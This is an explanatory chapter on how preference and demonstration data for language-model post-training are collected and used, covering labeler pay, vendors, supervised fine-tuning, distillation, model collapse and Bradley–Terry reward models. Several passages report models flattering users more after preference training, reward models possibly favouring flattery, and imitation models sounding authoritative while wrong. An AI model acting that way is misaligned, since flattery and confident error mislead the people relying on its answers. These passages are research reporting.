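The research behind the dataset found a problem that hiring more varied labelers can't fix. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. For each everyday prompt, participants chose among four responses, including three that the researchers had selected to reflect different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, matching only 41 percent of people's preferences.

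Labelers can only choose among the replies they are shown. If a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, a religious labeler may want a reply that mentions faith. If all four replies are secular, the labeler picks the best of them, and the data records a preference for that reply.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy was to ask one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15 to 60 percent. Models fine-tuned on such sets could learn to favour any of the values tested, and won about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons with the original model, up from little better than chance. The experiment shows that models can learn these preferences from more varied options, but not that people would like the resulting models better, because GPT-4o both labeled the data and judged the results.

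### Can one model serve people who disagree?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, examined what PRISM's 1,500 participants had written about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, and no other value reached 25 percent. But those who wanted truth meant different things by it. Some wanted expert consensus with sources, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted unpopular views they thought others were suppressing.

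People openly disagreed about other values. Of the 15 percent who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57 percent were in favour and 33 percent against. People also attached conditions, such as that AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture all this. They are probably right about the open disagreements, because a reward model's input is only a prompt and a response, which don't show which kind of person is asking. The argument is weaker for conditional preferences, since a request to sound human would be in the prompt. The respondents' answers were also brief first thoughts, and two people sorting them into categories agreed only moderately. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

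In a follow-up experiment, *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people need a model adapted to them individually. They brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries and had them talk to four models without knowing which was which. One had learned from everyone's pooled PRISM ratings, and another had also adapted to the individual participant. People preferred both to the generic model that both models were built from, but personal adaptation improved little on the pooled version.

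This is encouraging for the InstructGPT approach of training one model for everyone, as long as the ratings come from a varied group. But most participants had given only a couple of dozen judgments two years earlier, which may be too few to learn much about a person. Both fine-tuned models also flattered people more, so part of what they learned from the pool may have been the raters' shared weakness for flattery.

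### Buying data from a vendor

Most developers now buy comparisons from specialised companies. Lambert describes the usual process. The developer finds a vendor, signs a contract and agrees on detailed instructions. OpenAI's InstructGPT guidelines are a well-known example of such instructions. The developer may have to book labelers weeks ahead for subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding. The data then arrives in weekly batches, over about six weeks if the contract is worth around $500,000.

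The developer uses the first batches mainly to find misunderstandings, and often throws much of the data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model, provided the developer can train on each batch quickly enough to send back corrections. A team new to the work may reach the last weeks still collecting comparisons of outputs from a model it doesn't trust. Demonstrations are less urgent because they don't depend on what the current model produces.

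Lambert also reports that some vendors have delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action, and that standard contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing the data. This restriction helps explain why outsiders know so little about how developers collect it. Using a vendor also puts a company between the researchers and the labelers, whereas labelers in OpenAI's project could directly ask the people who had written the guidelines.

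### Pay and working conditions

Labelers' pay varies widely. NBC News found in 2023 that OpenAI paid some contractors as little as $15 an hour, according to Techzine's *OpenAI pays human contractors as little as $15 an hour*. The News notes in its account of one of them, Alexej Savreux, that they received no benefits. The InstructGPT paper thanks Savreux as a labeler. In OpenAI's voluntary survey of its labelers, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair, but they were answering the company that paid them.

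Workers in Kenya earned far less, between $1.32 and $2 an hour, according to a TIME investigation reported in Tech Newsday's *OpenAI underpaying Kenyan workers who are making platform less toxic*. They labeled disturbing text for a tool that detects harmful content, a separate job from ranking InstructGPT's answers. One worker suffered recurring visions after reading a graphic passage.

PRISM, an academic project, paid participants £9 an hour, and its follow-up paid £12. Meta's annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. At the top of the market, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate in October 2026. The workforce has changed along with the pay, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

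Better pay doesn't make the work secure. The 凤凰网 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer who had lost her work to ChatGPT and joined Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data. She and several hundred others wrote prompts, ideal answers and lists of criteria for judging answers, without knowing which developer they were for. The project stopped without warning two days after she started and never resumed. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with training to begin 45 minutes after she signed.

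In AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, American data workers complain of unpaid training, time pressure and unclear standards for evaluating their work. These conditions can also affect the data, because a labeler who is short of time and unsure how reviewers will judge the work has good reason to pick whatever looks safest.

### Labelers who use AI

Labelers can also have a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the people they paid to summarise research abstracts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used a language model. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a program that detects machine-written text. Mechanical Turk is an open marketplace, so the rate may be lower among screened contractors, but today's models are much better and their text is harder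 to detect.

A developer that pays for human demonstrations may therefore receive synthetic ones without knowing it. This is harder to detect with comparisons, because a labeler who asks a chatbot which answer is better submits only a click. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o played the part of each participant. It ranked the four models in roughly the same order as the people did, but it predicted individual people's choices poorly and was influenced more by the order of the answers than people were. Labelers who secretly rely on a model could produce data that looks plausible overall but lacks the individual differences that a varied group was supposed to provide.

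Most checks are modest. PRISM asked participants not to use a language model for their written answers. Meta used attention tests, and its staff or contractors read the explanations annotators gave for their choices. An explanation gives a reviewer more information than a click alone.

Closer monitoring also raises privacy concerns. In October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in Europe about Outlier, a Scale AI platform with more than 900,000 freelancers. Noyb alleges that the platform records keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds and repeatedly demands identity documents and video of workers' faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. Scale AI rejects the allegations and says that it discloses its practices and that workers agree to them. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*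 (Popular AI, 2026) reports that regulators had not found any wrongdoing by early November. Keystroke records can reveal pasted text, but not whether someone read a chatbot's verdict on a phone and then clicked the same answer.

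## Writing demonstrations and fine-tuning on them

Supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations works almost exactly like pretraining, except that the text is different and only part of it counts.

### Learning from a single answer

A developer first joins the prompt and the answer into one sequence, with markers to show where each begins. The model reads the whole sequence, but only its predictions of the answer affect training. Lambert explains that developers leave the prompt's tokens out so that the model learns to write responses, not to predict what users will ask. For a prompt *x* and an answer of *T* tokens, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

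$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a labeler's answer to "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career" begins "1. Ask a colleague". The table uses invented probabilities for these five tokens, before and after some training on similar answers:

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
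| . | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Ask | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| a | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| colleague | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| **Total** | | **9.32** | | **5.82** |

In each row, the model predicts the next token from the prompt and the labeler's words so far, even if it would have written something else. More than half of the improvement comes from the "1", because the model has learned that this kind of request calls for a numbered list, not another writing exercise. The loss on "Ask" stays high because "Take", "Find" and many other words could begin an equally good idea.

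The answer ends with a marker that the model also has to predict, so it learns to stop. Lambert suggests observing this by fine-tuning a pretrained model with about a billion parameters on No Robots, a set of roughly 10,000 examples written by people. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt. After a few hundred updates, it answers concisely and stops.

Updates in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) are much smaller than in pretraining, which helps the model keep what it learned in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model that Lambert uses as an example, the peak learning rate (which sets the size of the updates) was 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT.

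### Sixteen passes over short answers

Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on the full set of demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, the loss on demonstrations held back from training began to rise, which usually means a model is memorising its training data and is often a reason to stop. They continued because the reward model's scores and people's ratings were still improving.

The InstructGPT paper doesn't explain the mismatch, but a likely reason is that the loss depends on one labeler's exact words. Suppose that after many passes over the training data, the model almost always starts career advice with "Ask", and the probability it gives to "Take" has dropped from 0.05 to 0.005. If a held-out answer starts with "Take", the loss on that token rises from 3.00 to 5.30, even though the model's own answer could still be better than before.

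The researchers therefore used the reward model to choose the final version of each SFT model, so labelers' comparisons had some influence even on the models trained only on demonstrations. The models used to start reinforcement learning were trained differently, with just two passes over the demonstrations and 10 percent pretraining text mixed in. So the SFT baseline in OpenAI's evaluations is not the model that InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from.

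Most of the demonstrations were very short. They averaged 38 tokens for prompts that labelers wrote and 88 for prompts from customers. Many of the labelers' prompts came from few-shot templates like the one about tweets, where the whole answer might be "Positive". At these average lengths, the training demonstrations total about 555,000 tokens, roughly the length of four or five novels.

### How few demonstrations are enough

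A year later, in *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested how little of this writing a model needs. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. They wrote 200 of the answers themselves. Another 600 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, 150 were stories from a Reddit forum, and 50 came from an academic collection.

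People compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer to be as good or better 43 percent of the time against GPT-4, and 65 percent of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The comparison with DaVinci003 is weak evidence about RLHF itself, because the two systems started from different pretrained models. In a fairer comparison, people also preferred LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written examples, although LIMA was trained on far fewer.

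The researchers then trained a smaller model on different datasets and had ChatGPT grade its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the score by about half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions also worked better than wikiHow's, which nearly all ask how to do something. Adding more examples of the same kind did little. Like OpenAI, the researchers found that loss on held-out text was a poor guide to quality, so they chose the final version by reading its answers.

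LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment") used only 1,000 training examples, but each gave the model an example of how to sustain a long, organised response. The answers averaged nearly 700 tokens and total about 685,000, more than all of InstructGPT's training demonstrations combined.

Zhou and colleagues took their result as evidence for their "superficial alignment hypothesis". It holds that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use with people. The numbered list in the table fits this well, since GPT-3 had presumably seen plenty of career advice and needed to learn when to give it.

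The hypothesis is vague about what counts as superficial, and critics have pointed to tasks where performance keeps rising with much more fine-tuning. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) restates it in terms of the length of program needed to get a given performance out of a model. On this measure, post-training makes it much easier to reach performance that was already possible with the pretrained model. This claim is easier to defend, but it makes "superficial" a poor word for a change that lets ordinary users get at the model's abilities. Lambert says small, focused datasets can work well for chat, but not for harder skills such as mathematics and coding.

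Meta also found that it needed fewer demonstrations than it had expected. *Llama 2* (2023) describes setting aside millions of examples from outside datasets, many of them too repetitive or poorly written, and using a smaller set from paid annotators, who wrote both the prompts and the answers. One published example is a poem for memorising the first ten elements of the periodic table. It covers all ten, but some lines are awkward, and the one on oxygen is hard to follow.

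Meta stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. Its researchers compared 180 of them with the trained model's answers and were surprised that the answers were often just as good. They decided to put more of the annotators' time into comparisons, and eventually collected more than 1.4 million.

That was a sensible use of the money. Once a model writes about as well as the people teaching it, another demonstration on the same kind of task adds little. But someone who couldn't write a better poem than the model may still be able to pick the better of two poems. However, a check of 180 examples doesn't show that people had nothing left to teach the model. Meta also found that data from different vendors produced noticeably different results, so more skilled writers might have stayed ahead of the model for longer.

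### Why models took over the writing

Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that within a year or two, models had become far better than people at writing answers. In 2026, he judged that synthetic data had "largely won" for supervised fine-tuning, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He dates the change to GPT-4-class models. Earlier models, such as Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, were too unreliable to write or check training data on their own.

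Cost and volume also favored model-written demonstrations. A developer can revise a model's instructions and regenerate every answer, but rewriting thousands of human demonstrations would mean hiring people again. Alpaca contains about 10 million tokens, Tülu 3 about 500 million, and OpenThoughts 3, a set of worked reasoning problems, about 10 billion. At a thousand words an hour, writing 10 billion tokens by hand would take a few thousand people a year.

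In this kind of distillation, the stronger model (the teacher) writes the answers, and the model in training (the student) learns from them. The loss can be the same as for human demonstrations.

A teacher can also provide something that no labeler can. The labeler in the earlier example wrote "Ask", so the other good openings got no credit. A teacher gives a probability to every possible next token, perhaps 0.05 to "Ask", 0.06 to "Take" and 0.04 to "Find". The student can learn from all of them at once by minimising, at each position,

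$$-\sum_{k} q(k)\log p(k)$$

where *q(k)* is the teacher's probability for token *k* and *p(k)* is the student's.

In a newer version, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores each token by log *q* − log *p*. Suppose the student begins its third idea with "Quit", a word it gave a probability *p* of 0.20 and the teacher gives a probability *q* of 0.02. The score is about −2.3, so training makes that word less likely there. Stiennon and colleagues noticed in 2020 that a model that learns only from other people's text gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this weakness of human demonstrations because the student trains on its own answers.

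Lambert reports that several leading models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, use some form of this. It often requires the teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens. The developer also needs the teacher's probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model don't usually provide.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows how little human writing a large fine-tuning set can contain. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model on about 805,000 examples, averaging more than 5,000 tokens each. For about 600,000 reasoning problems, an earlier version of the model made several attempts, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It could do this because most of the problems had answers that a program or another model could check.

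Annotators still set the style of the first reasoning examples by rewriting some of a previous model's working to sound more natural and conversational. DeepSeek then gave these rewrites to another model as examples to follow, rather than using them directly as training data, and annotators checked what that model wrote.

### Copying the style without the ability

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made the strongest early objection to distillation in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters on answers from ChatGPT, mostly from conversations people had shared online. The results looked excellent at first, with crowdworkers rating about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

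Tests of knowledge told a different story. Natural Questions asks for short facts, such as who sang a particular song. The table gives the scores before and after fine-tuning, with ChatGPT at 31:

| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | LLaMA, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No imitation data | 17 | 20 |
| ChatGPT's answers to all kinds of prompts | 10 | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 22 | 27 |

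Imitating ChatGPT broadly made both models worse at recalling facts but made them sound much more like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13 percent of the time, the imitation model 81 percent, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83 percent. GPT-4 judged that 57 percent of the original model's answers had an authoritative tone, compared with 98 percent of the imitation model's. In one example, the imitation model compared two learning algorithms in a tidy list, much as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

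Crowdworkers without specialist knowledge had mistaken confidence for accuracy, which is a serious warning about human evaluation as well as distillation. Gudibande and colleagues also worried that training a model to state facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess. Human demonstrations can have the same effect, since a labeler who looks something up may write an answer the model had no basis for.

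Later results have weakened the objection a good deal. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) collects two comparisons from developers' own reports. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions averaged 71.55 across benchmarks, against 58.45 for a counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning. Mistral found a smaller gap, 60.71 against 58.91. Copying a tone could not produce these gains in problem solving. But both comparisons are with reinforcement learning, so they don't show how the small models would have done with solutions written by experts.

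The later work also met conditions that the 2023 experiments did not. Gudibande and colleagues had said that closing the gap would take far more imitation data or better pretrained models, and developers now have both. *OpenThoughts* (2025) tested where to find questions, how to filter them, how many answers to collect for each, whether to check the answers and which teacher to use. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that this took more than 1,000 controlled experiments. The resulting dataset has 1.2 million examples, about 850,000 of them in mathematics. Even in 2023, imitation worked when the training data matched the test, as the last row of the table shows.

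Distillation still doesn't transfer everything. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that student models improved in most tests but gained little on some logic tasks. Even a much stronger teacher gave no consistent advantage in spotting formal fallacies. The original objection is strongest for broad factual knowledge, which a student can't get from examples that never mention the facts.

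### What else a student inherits

A model fine-tuned on another model's outputs learns more than the skill the developer wanted. Gudibande and colleagues noticed a welcome side effect of this kind in their imitation models, which became less toxic because they had also learned from ChatGPT to decline certain requests.

*Imprinting* (2026) tested whether student models pick up a teacher model's attitudes when the training is meant to teach something else. The researchers distilled task skills from teachers that differed in how willing they were to accept harm for practical ends. Students of Qwen teachers took on the teacher's attitude along with the skill, but the effect was weaker and less consistent with Mistral teachers. The effect appeared even when the students wrote all the text and learned only from the teacher's scores, so filtering the teacher's writing for objectionable passages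 might not prevent it.

When people write the demonstrations, the developer sets out what it wants in guidelines, which labelers can question. A developer that distils another company's model also takes on that company's choices, including ones the developer has never seen written down. For example, DeepSeek made its model use "I" more often in its reasoning because users found this more engaging. It acknowledged that the style could lead people to trust the model too much. Another model trained on these answers would probably pick up the same style, whether or not its developer had considered the risk.

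### Whether training on model text makes models worse

If each generation of models learns from the output of the one before, errors could build up, a problem researchers call model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes two stages. A model first loses rare content, and later its output becomes narrow and bears little resemblance to the original data.

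Rare content can be lost by chance alone. Suppose one in 1,000 of a model's answers to career questions suggests working part-time while training as a carpenter, and a developer collects 500 of these answers. The probability that none of them contains this idea is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 percent. If none does, a new model trained only on those answers might never suggest it, and then neither would its successors.

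Shumailov and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, then training each later generation on text produced by the previous one. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. The model trained on the real text scored 34. Perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations saw none of that text, but only slightly when each generation also saw a random 10 percent of it.

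The set-up was harsher than most real training. The researchers didn't filter the generated text, and they produced it with a search method that favours the most likely wording, which by itself would tend to remove unusual phrases.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned another assumption, that new data replaces the old. They trained a series of small models on children's stories. Performance declined when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed the same or improved when they added the new stories to everything collected before. The larger amount of data explains only part of this difference, because performance still declined, though more slowly, when they used an equally large set made only of the latest model's stories.

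They also showed why for a series of linear models, a simple mathematical case. If data accumulates, each new round matters less, and the error added in round *n* is proportional to 1/*n*². The sum of the 1/*n*² terms never exceeds about 1.64, however many rounds there are. If data is replaced, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total keeps growing.

This is good evidence that collapse isn't inevitable, but it doesn't quite show that human writing prevents it. The "real" stories in the language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the original data that kept the models stable was synthetic too. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, keeping the old data greatly slowed the decline, but later models seemed to stop producing details such as glasses, even though they still varied broad features.

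Reviews from 2026 differ on how much real data is enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that a high enough share of it keeps training stable. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because researchers use "collapse" to mean different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that grows without limit, while the proof concerns whether adding more data continues to help, and a model could stop improving without getting steadily worse.

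The danger is even smaller in fine-tuning on answers. The teacher model is usually better than the student, developers discard bad answers, and they rarely repeat the process many times without adding outside data. Lambert thinks that varied teachers, strong filters and some human data largely avoid the problem, and the success of today's synthetic datasets supports this view.

However, an average can hide losses in individual skills. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* examined the separate skills of a Llama model trained on accumulated synthetic mathematics problems. The model got better at problems about money, where it was already strong, and worse at algebra, where it was weak. Without intervention, a model tends to generate more examples of what it can already do.

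The researchers identified the weak skills, generated problems that needed them, and kept those on which the model's answers were split among several plausible ones. For a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, this raised the average score on four reasoning tests from 71.10 to 72.86. Training on human data gave 71.92, and ordinary Self-Instruct, which also uses synthetic data, gave 71.45. All these differences are small. The method also benefited from a stronger model that could check the answers. Nobody has a comparable way to find out whether a model has become worse at advising nurses while getting better at advising programmers.

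### Where people still write answers

A company with the best available model can't train it on the outputs of a stronger one. It can generate many attempts and keep the good ones, as DeepSeek did, but only if the model sometimes succeeds and the company can recognise when it has. Expert writing is most valuable when one of these conditions fails. For example, the model may never solve a very hard problem, or it may answer a question of legal judgment well when no automatic check can tell that answer from a bad one.

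This fits Lambert's exception for the hardest reasoning problems, and companies still pay for such work. The Mercor project that stopped after two days, for example, required ideal answers as well as criteria for judging answers. The developer can apply those criteria to answers the writers never saw, so they may be worth more to the developer than the ideal answers.

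## Collecting comparisons and training the reward model

People can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't have written either. A labeler may struggle to think of five ways to regain enthusiasm for a career but still see that one list is specific and another is padding. Lambert thinks this is a large part of why comparisons work so well. It also explains why Meta shifted its annotators' time to comparisons once Llama 2 could write about as well as they did.

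A comparison contains less information than a demonstration because it records only that a labeler preferred one answer to another, and both may be bad. If both answers tell the user to resign tomorrow, the labeler picks the less reckless one, and the record looks the same as if both had been excellent. Developers therefore need many comparisons, and how they collect them matters.

### Ratings, rankings and ties

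Rating each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, requires more consistency from labelers than comparing answers does, because a 4 has to mean the same thing on every prompt and every day. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons are often easier and more reliable.

Ratings are also coarse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had annotators rate two answers for helpfulness and then choose between them. When both answers had the same rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference 45.5 percent of the time.

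The researchers then trained the same Llama model on each kind of data and tested it on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. The model trained on helpfulness ratings picked the better answer 93.0 percent of the time, compared with 91.5 percent for the model trained on preferences in the usual way. Giving strong preferences more weight than slight ones raised the preference model's accuracy to 92.7 percent. Training on ratings first and then on the weighted preferences raised it to 93.7 percent. These differences are small, so the format probably matters less than careful labeling.

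OpenAI's labelers rated each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the outputs for each prompt. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings.

Slight preferences are less dependable than strong ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember earlier conversations, ten participants repeated their choices after three days without seeing their original ones. They preferred the same answer in only 68 percent of 75 comparisons. The slight preferences were inconsistent enough that the researchers tested models only on the strong ones. Another option is to keep the slight preferences and label them as slight. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model trained on the strength of each preference was appropriately less confident when the choice was close.

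OpenAI encouraged labelers to mark similar outputs as tied, then dropped the ties before training. NVIDIA didn't let its annotators mark ties because it wanted them to look harder for small differences. Their choices still averaged out to no preference in 22 percent of samples, which NVIDIA also left out of training.

Leaving ties out of training is reasonable, since a close call is weak evidence about which answer is better. But a reward model that never trains on ties gets no direct evidence that two different answers can be equally good. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models can handle such cases, using requests like "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score "red" and "green" about the same, and both well above any wrong answer.

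### Which answers to compare

OpenAI had labelers rank four to nine outputs per prompt. A ranking of *K* outputs contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 pairs and nine give 36. This saves a lot of reading, because a labeler reads nine outputs instead of the 72 that 36 separate comparisons would require. But the pairs are not independent. If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A must rank above C. There are 362,880 ways to order nine outputs, so a full ranking contains at most as much information as 18 or 19 yes-or-no choices.

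Developers also have to decide which model writes the answers. According to Lambert, people usually assume that comparisons work best when they are on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Different models tend to write different kinds of answers. If none of the answers in the comparisons flatter the user, the reward model isn't trained to score flattery, and it may give high scores to a model that starts to flatter. Even on-policy comparisons go out of date as training changes the model, much as judgments of early play in Pong were a poor guide to later play.

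*CroCo* (2026) tested this on EuroLLM-9B, a model for European languages. Training on comparisons of its own answers improved the model in 10 of 14 settings. Training on comparisons of another model's answers improved it by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all. The experiment used DPO, which needs no reward model, so it is only indirect evidence about reward models.

One way to stay on-policy is to collect comparisons in batches and retrain the reward model after each. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) did this for chat models already in public use. Each batch captured somewhat different preferences, but the reward model stayed accurate on old batches as new ones were added, which the researchers attribute to changing the annotation guidelines as little as possible. OpenAI did less of this repeated collection and retraining, and took most of its comparisons from SFT models.

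In conversations, labelers usually compare only the final reply. They can also compare the replies at every turn, and the conversation then continues from the one they prefer. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by InstructGPT co-author John Schulman, about whether the same person should write the prompts and judge the replies. Someone who has just told a chatbot their opinion may prefer the reply that agrees with it. But using a different judge is impractical in a live conversation, because the prompt writer has to wait for the verdict before sending the next message. Preferences in live conversation also seem harder to predict, and *CharacterFlywheel* reports predicting them with accuracy close to chance.

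### Turning choices into scores

A ranking gives an order, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. The usual way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has an underlying score *r*. A labeler perceives this score with some random error and picks whichever answer seems better. Zeng and colleagues show that if the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, then

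$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

Training a reward model means finding scores that make the labelers' actual choices probable. If a labeler preferred A to B, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

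This is the same idea as in pretraining, with the labeler's choice in place of the next token.

The gap between two responses' scores reflects how often labelers agree. If 84 out of 100 labelers prefer A, the average loss is lowest when A scores about 1.66 higher than B. If all 100 prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. When only one labeler judges each pair, as in most of OpenAI's data, every pair looks unanimous. The reward model can then learn that a choice was close only if labelers chose differently on similar pairs.

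The Bradley–Terry model also gives two answers equal scores whether labelers are evenly split between them or can't tell them apart. For example, blunt career advice and encouragement would score the same if half the labelers strongly preferred one and half strongly preferred the other.

### The career prompt, scored

Suppose the model writes four answers to "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Answer A gives five specific ideas, B gives five vague ones in polished prose, C stops after four, and D ignores the request and writes another question. The labeler ranks them A, B, C, D. A partly trained reward model gives them scores of 1.0, 1.5, 0 and −1.0, so it wrongly scores B above A.

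| Pair (labeler's choice first) | Difference in score | Probability of the labeler's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.974 |
| A, C | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| A, D | 2.0 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| B, C | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 |
| B, D | 2.5 | 0.924 | 0.079 |
| C, D | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.335** |

The mistake about A and B accounts for almost half of the total loss and has the most effect on training. Each pair pushes the preferred answer's score up and the other's down, with a strength equal to one minus the probability in the table. The strength is 0.62 for A and B, but only 0.08 for B and D, which the reward model already ranked correctly.

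Together, the six pairs give an upward push of 1.01 on A and downward pushes of 0.36 on B, 0.18 on C and 0.46 on D. Losing to A gives B a downward push of 0.62, but its wins over C and D partly offset this. The training loss is an average over the six pairs, so a single step might move each score by a sixth of these amounts. A would rise to 1.17 and B would fall to 1.44. After three such steps, A would be ahead of B.

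In a real reward model, all scores come from the same parameters, so they can't change independently like this. The model is useful because raising A's score above B's also changes the scores of other specific and vague answers, including answers to prompts that no labeler has seen.

### How OpenAI trained its reward model

Ouyang and colleagues built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They replaced its last layer, which outputs a probability for each possible next token, with one that outputs a single number. They used the same reward model for all three sizes of InstructGPT. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could sometimes reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, and using it for reinforcement learning would have taken far more computing power.

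The 33,207 training prompts produced between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped ties. When they shuffled the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, learning particular answers instead of what made them good. An answer from a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model trained on the same text up to eight times.

The researchers solved this by using all the pairs from one prompt in the same update. Each update covered 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. Grouping the pairs also required much less computation, because the reward model could score each of a prompt's nine answers once and reuse the scores for all 36 pairs.

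Even then, the reward model quickly got worse on comparisons outside its training set when it went through the data more than once. More than one pass may work with other data, since eight of the 18 best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained had gone through their data twice.

The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score wouldn't change it. Because this leaves the zero point arbitrary, the researchers' last step was to shift the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score then means that an answer scores higher than the average demonstration.

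The reward model's scores still aren't comparable between prompts. Labelers only compared answers to the same prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave the loss unchanged. A career answer that scores 1.2 isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 0.4.

### Using only the best answer

Many developers now train on one pair per prompt instead of every pair. A model writes *N* answers, a judge picks the best, and the developers pair it with either the worst answer or a random one from the rest. For the career prompt, this might leave only the pair A and D, and it would never produce B and C.

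Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. Their simplest case assumes a judge who never makes mistakes and a losing answer drawn separately from the same model. If there are many possible answers, the score of an answer comes to roughly

$$(N-1)\log F + \text{constant}$$

where *F* is the share of the model's answers that are no better than this one.

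The reward model gets the order right, but the size of the gap between two scores doesn't show how much better one answer is. If one answer beats 90 percent of the others and another beats 50 percent, the gap between them is about 1.8 with *N* = 4 and about 8.8 with *N* = 16, although the answers haven't changed. The gap also depends on how many of the model's other answers fall between the two.

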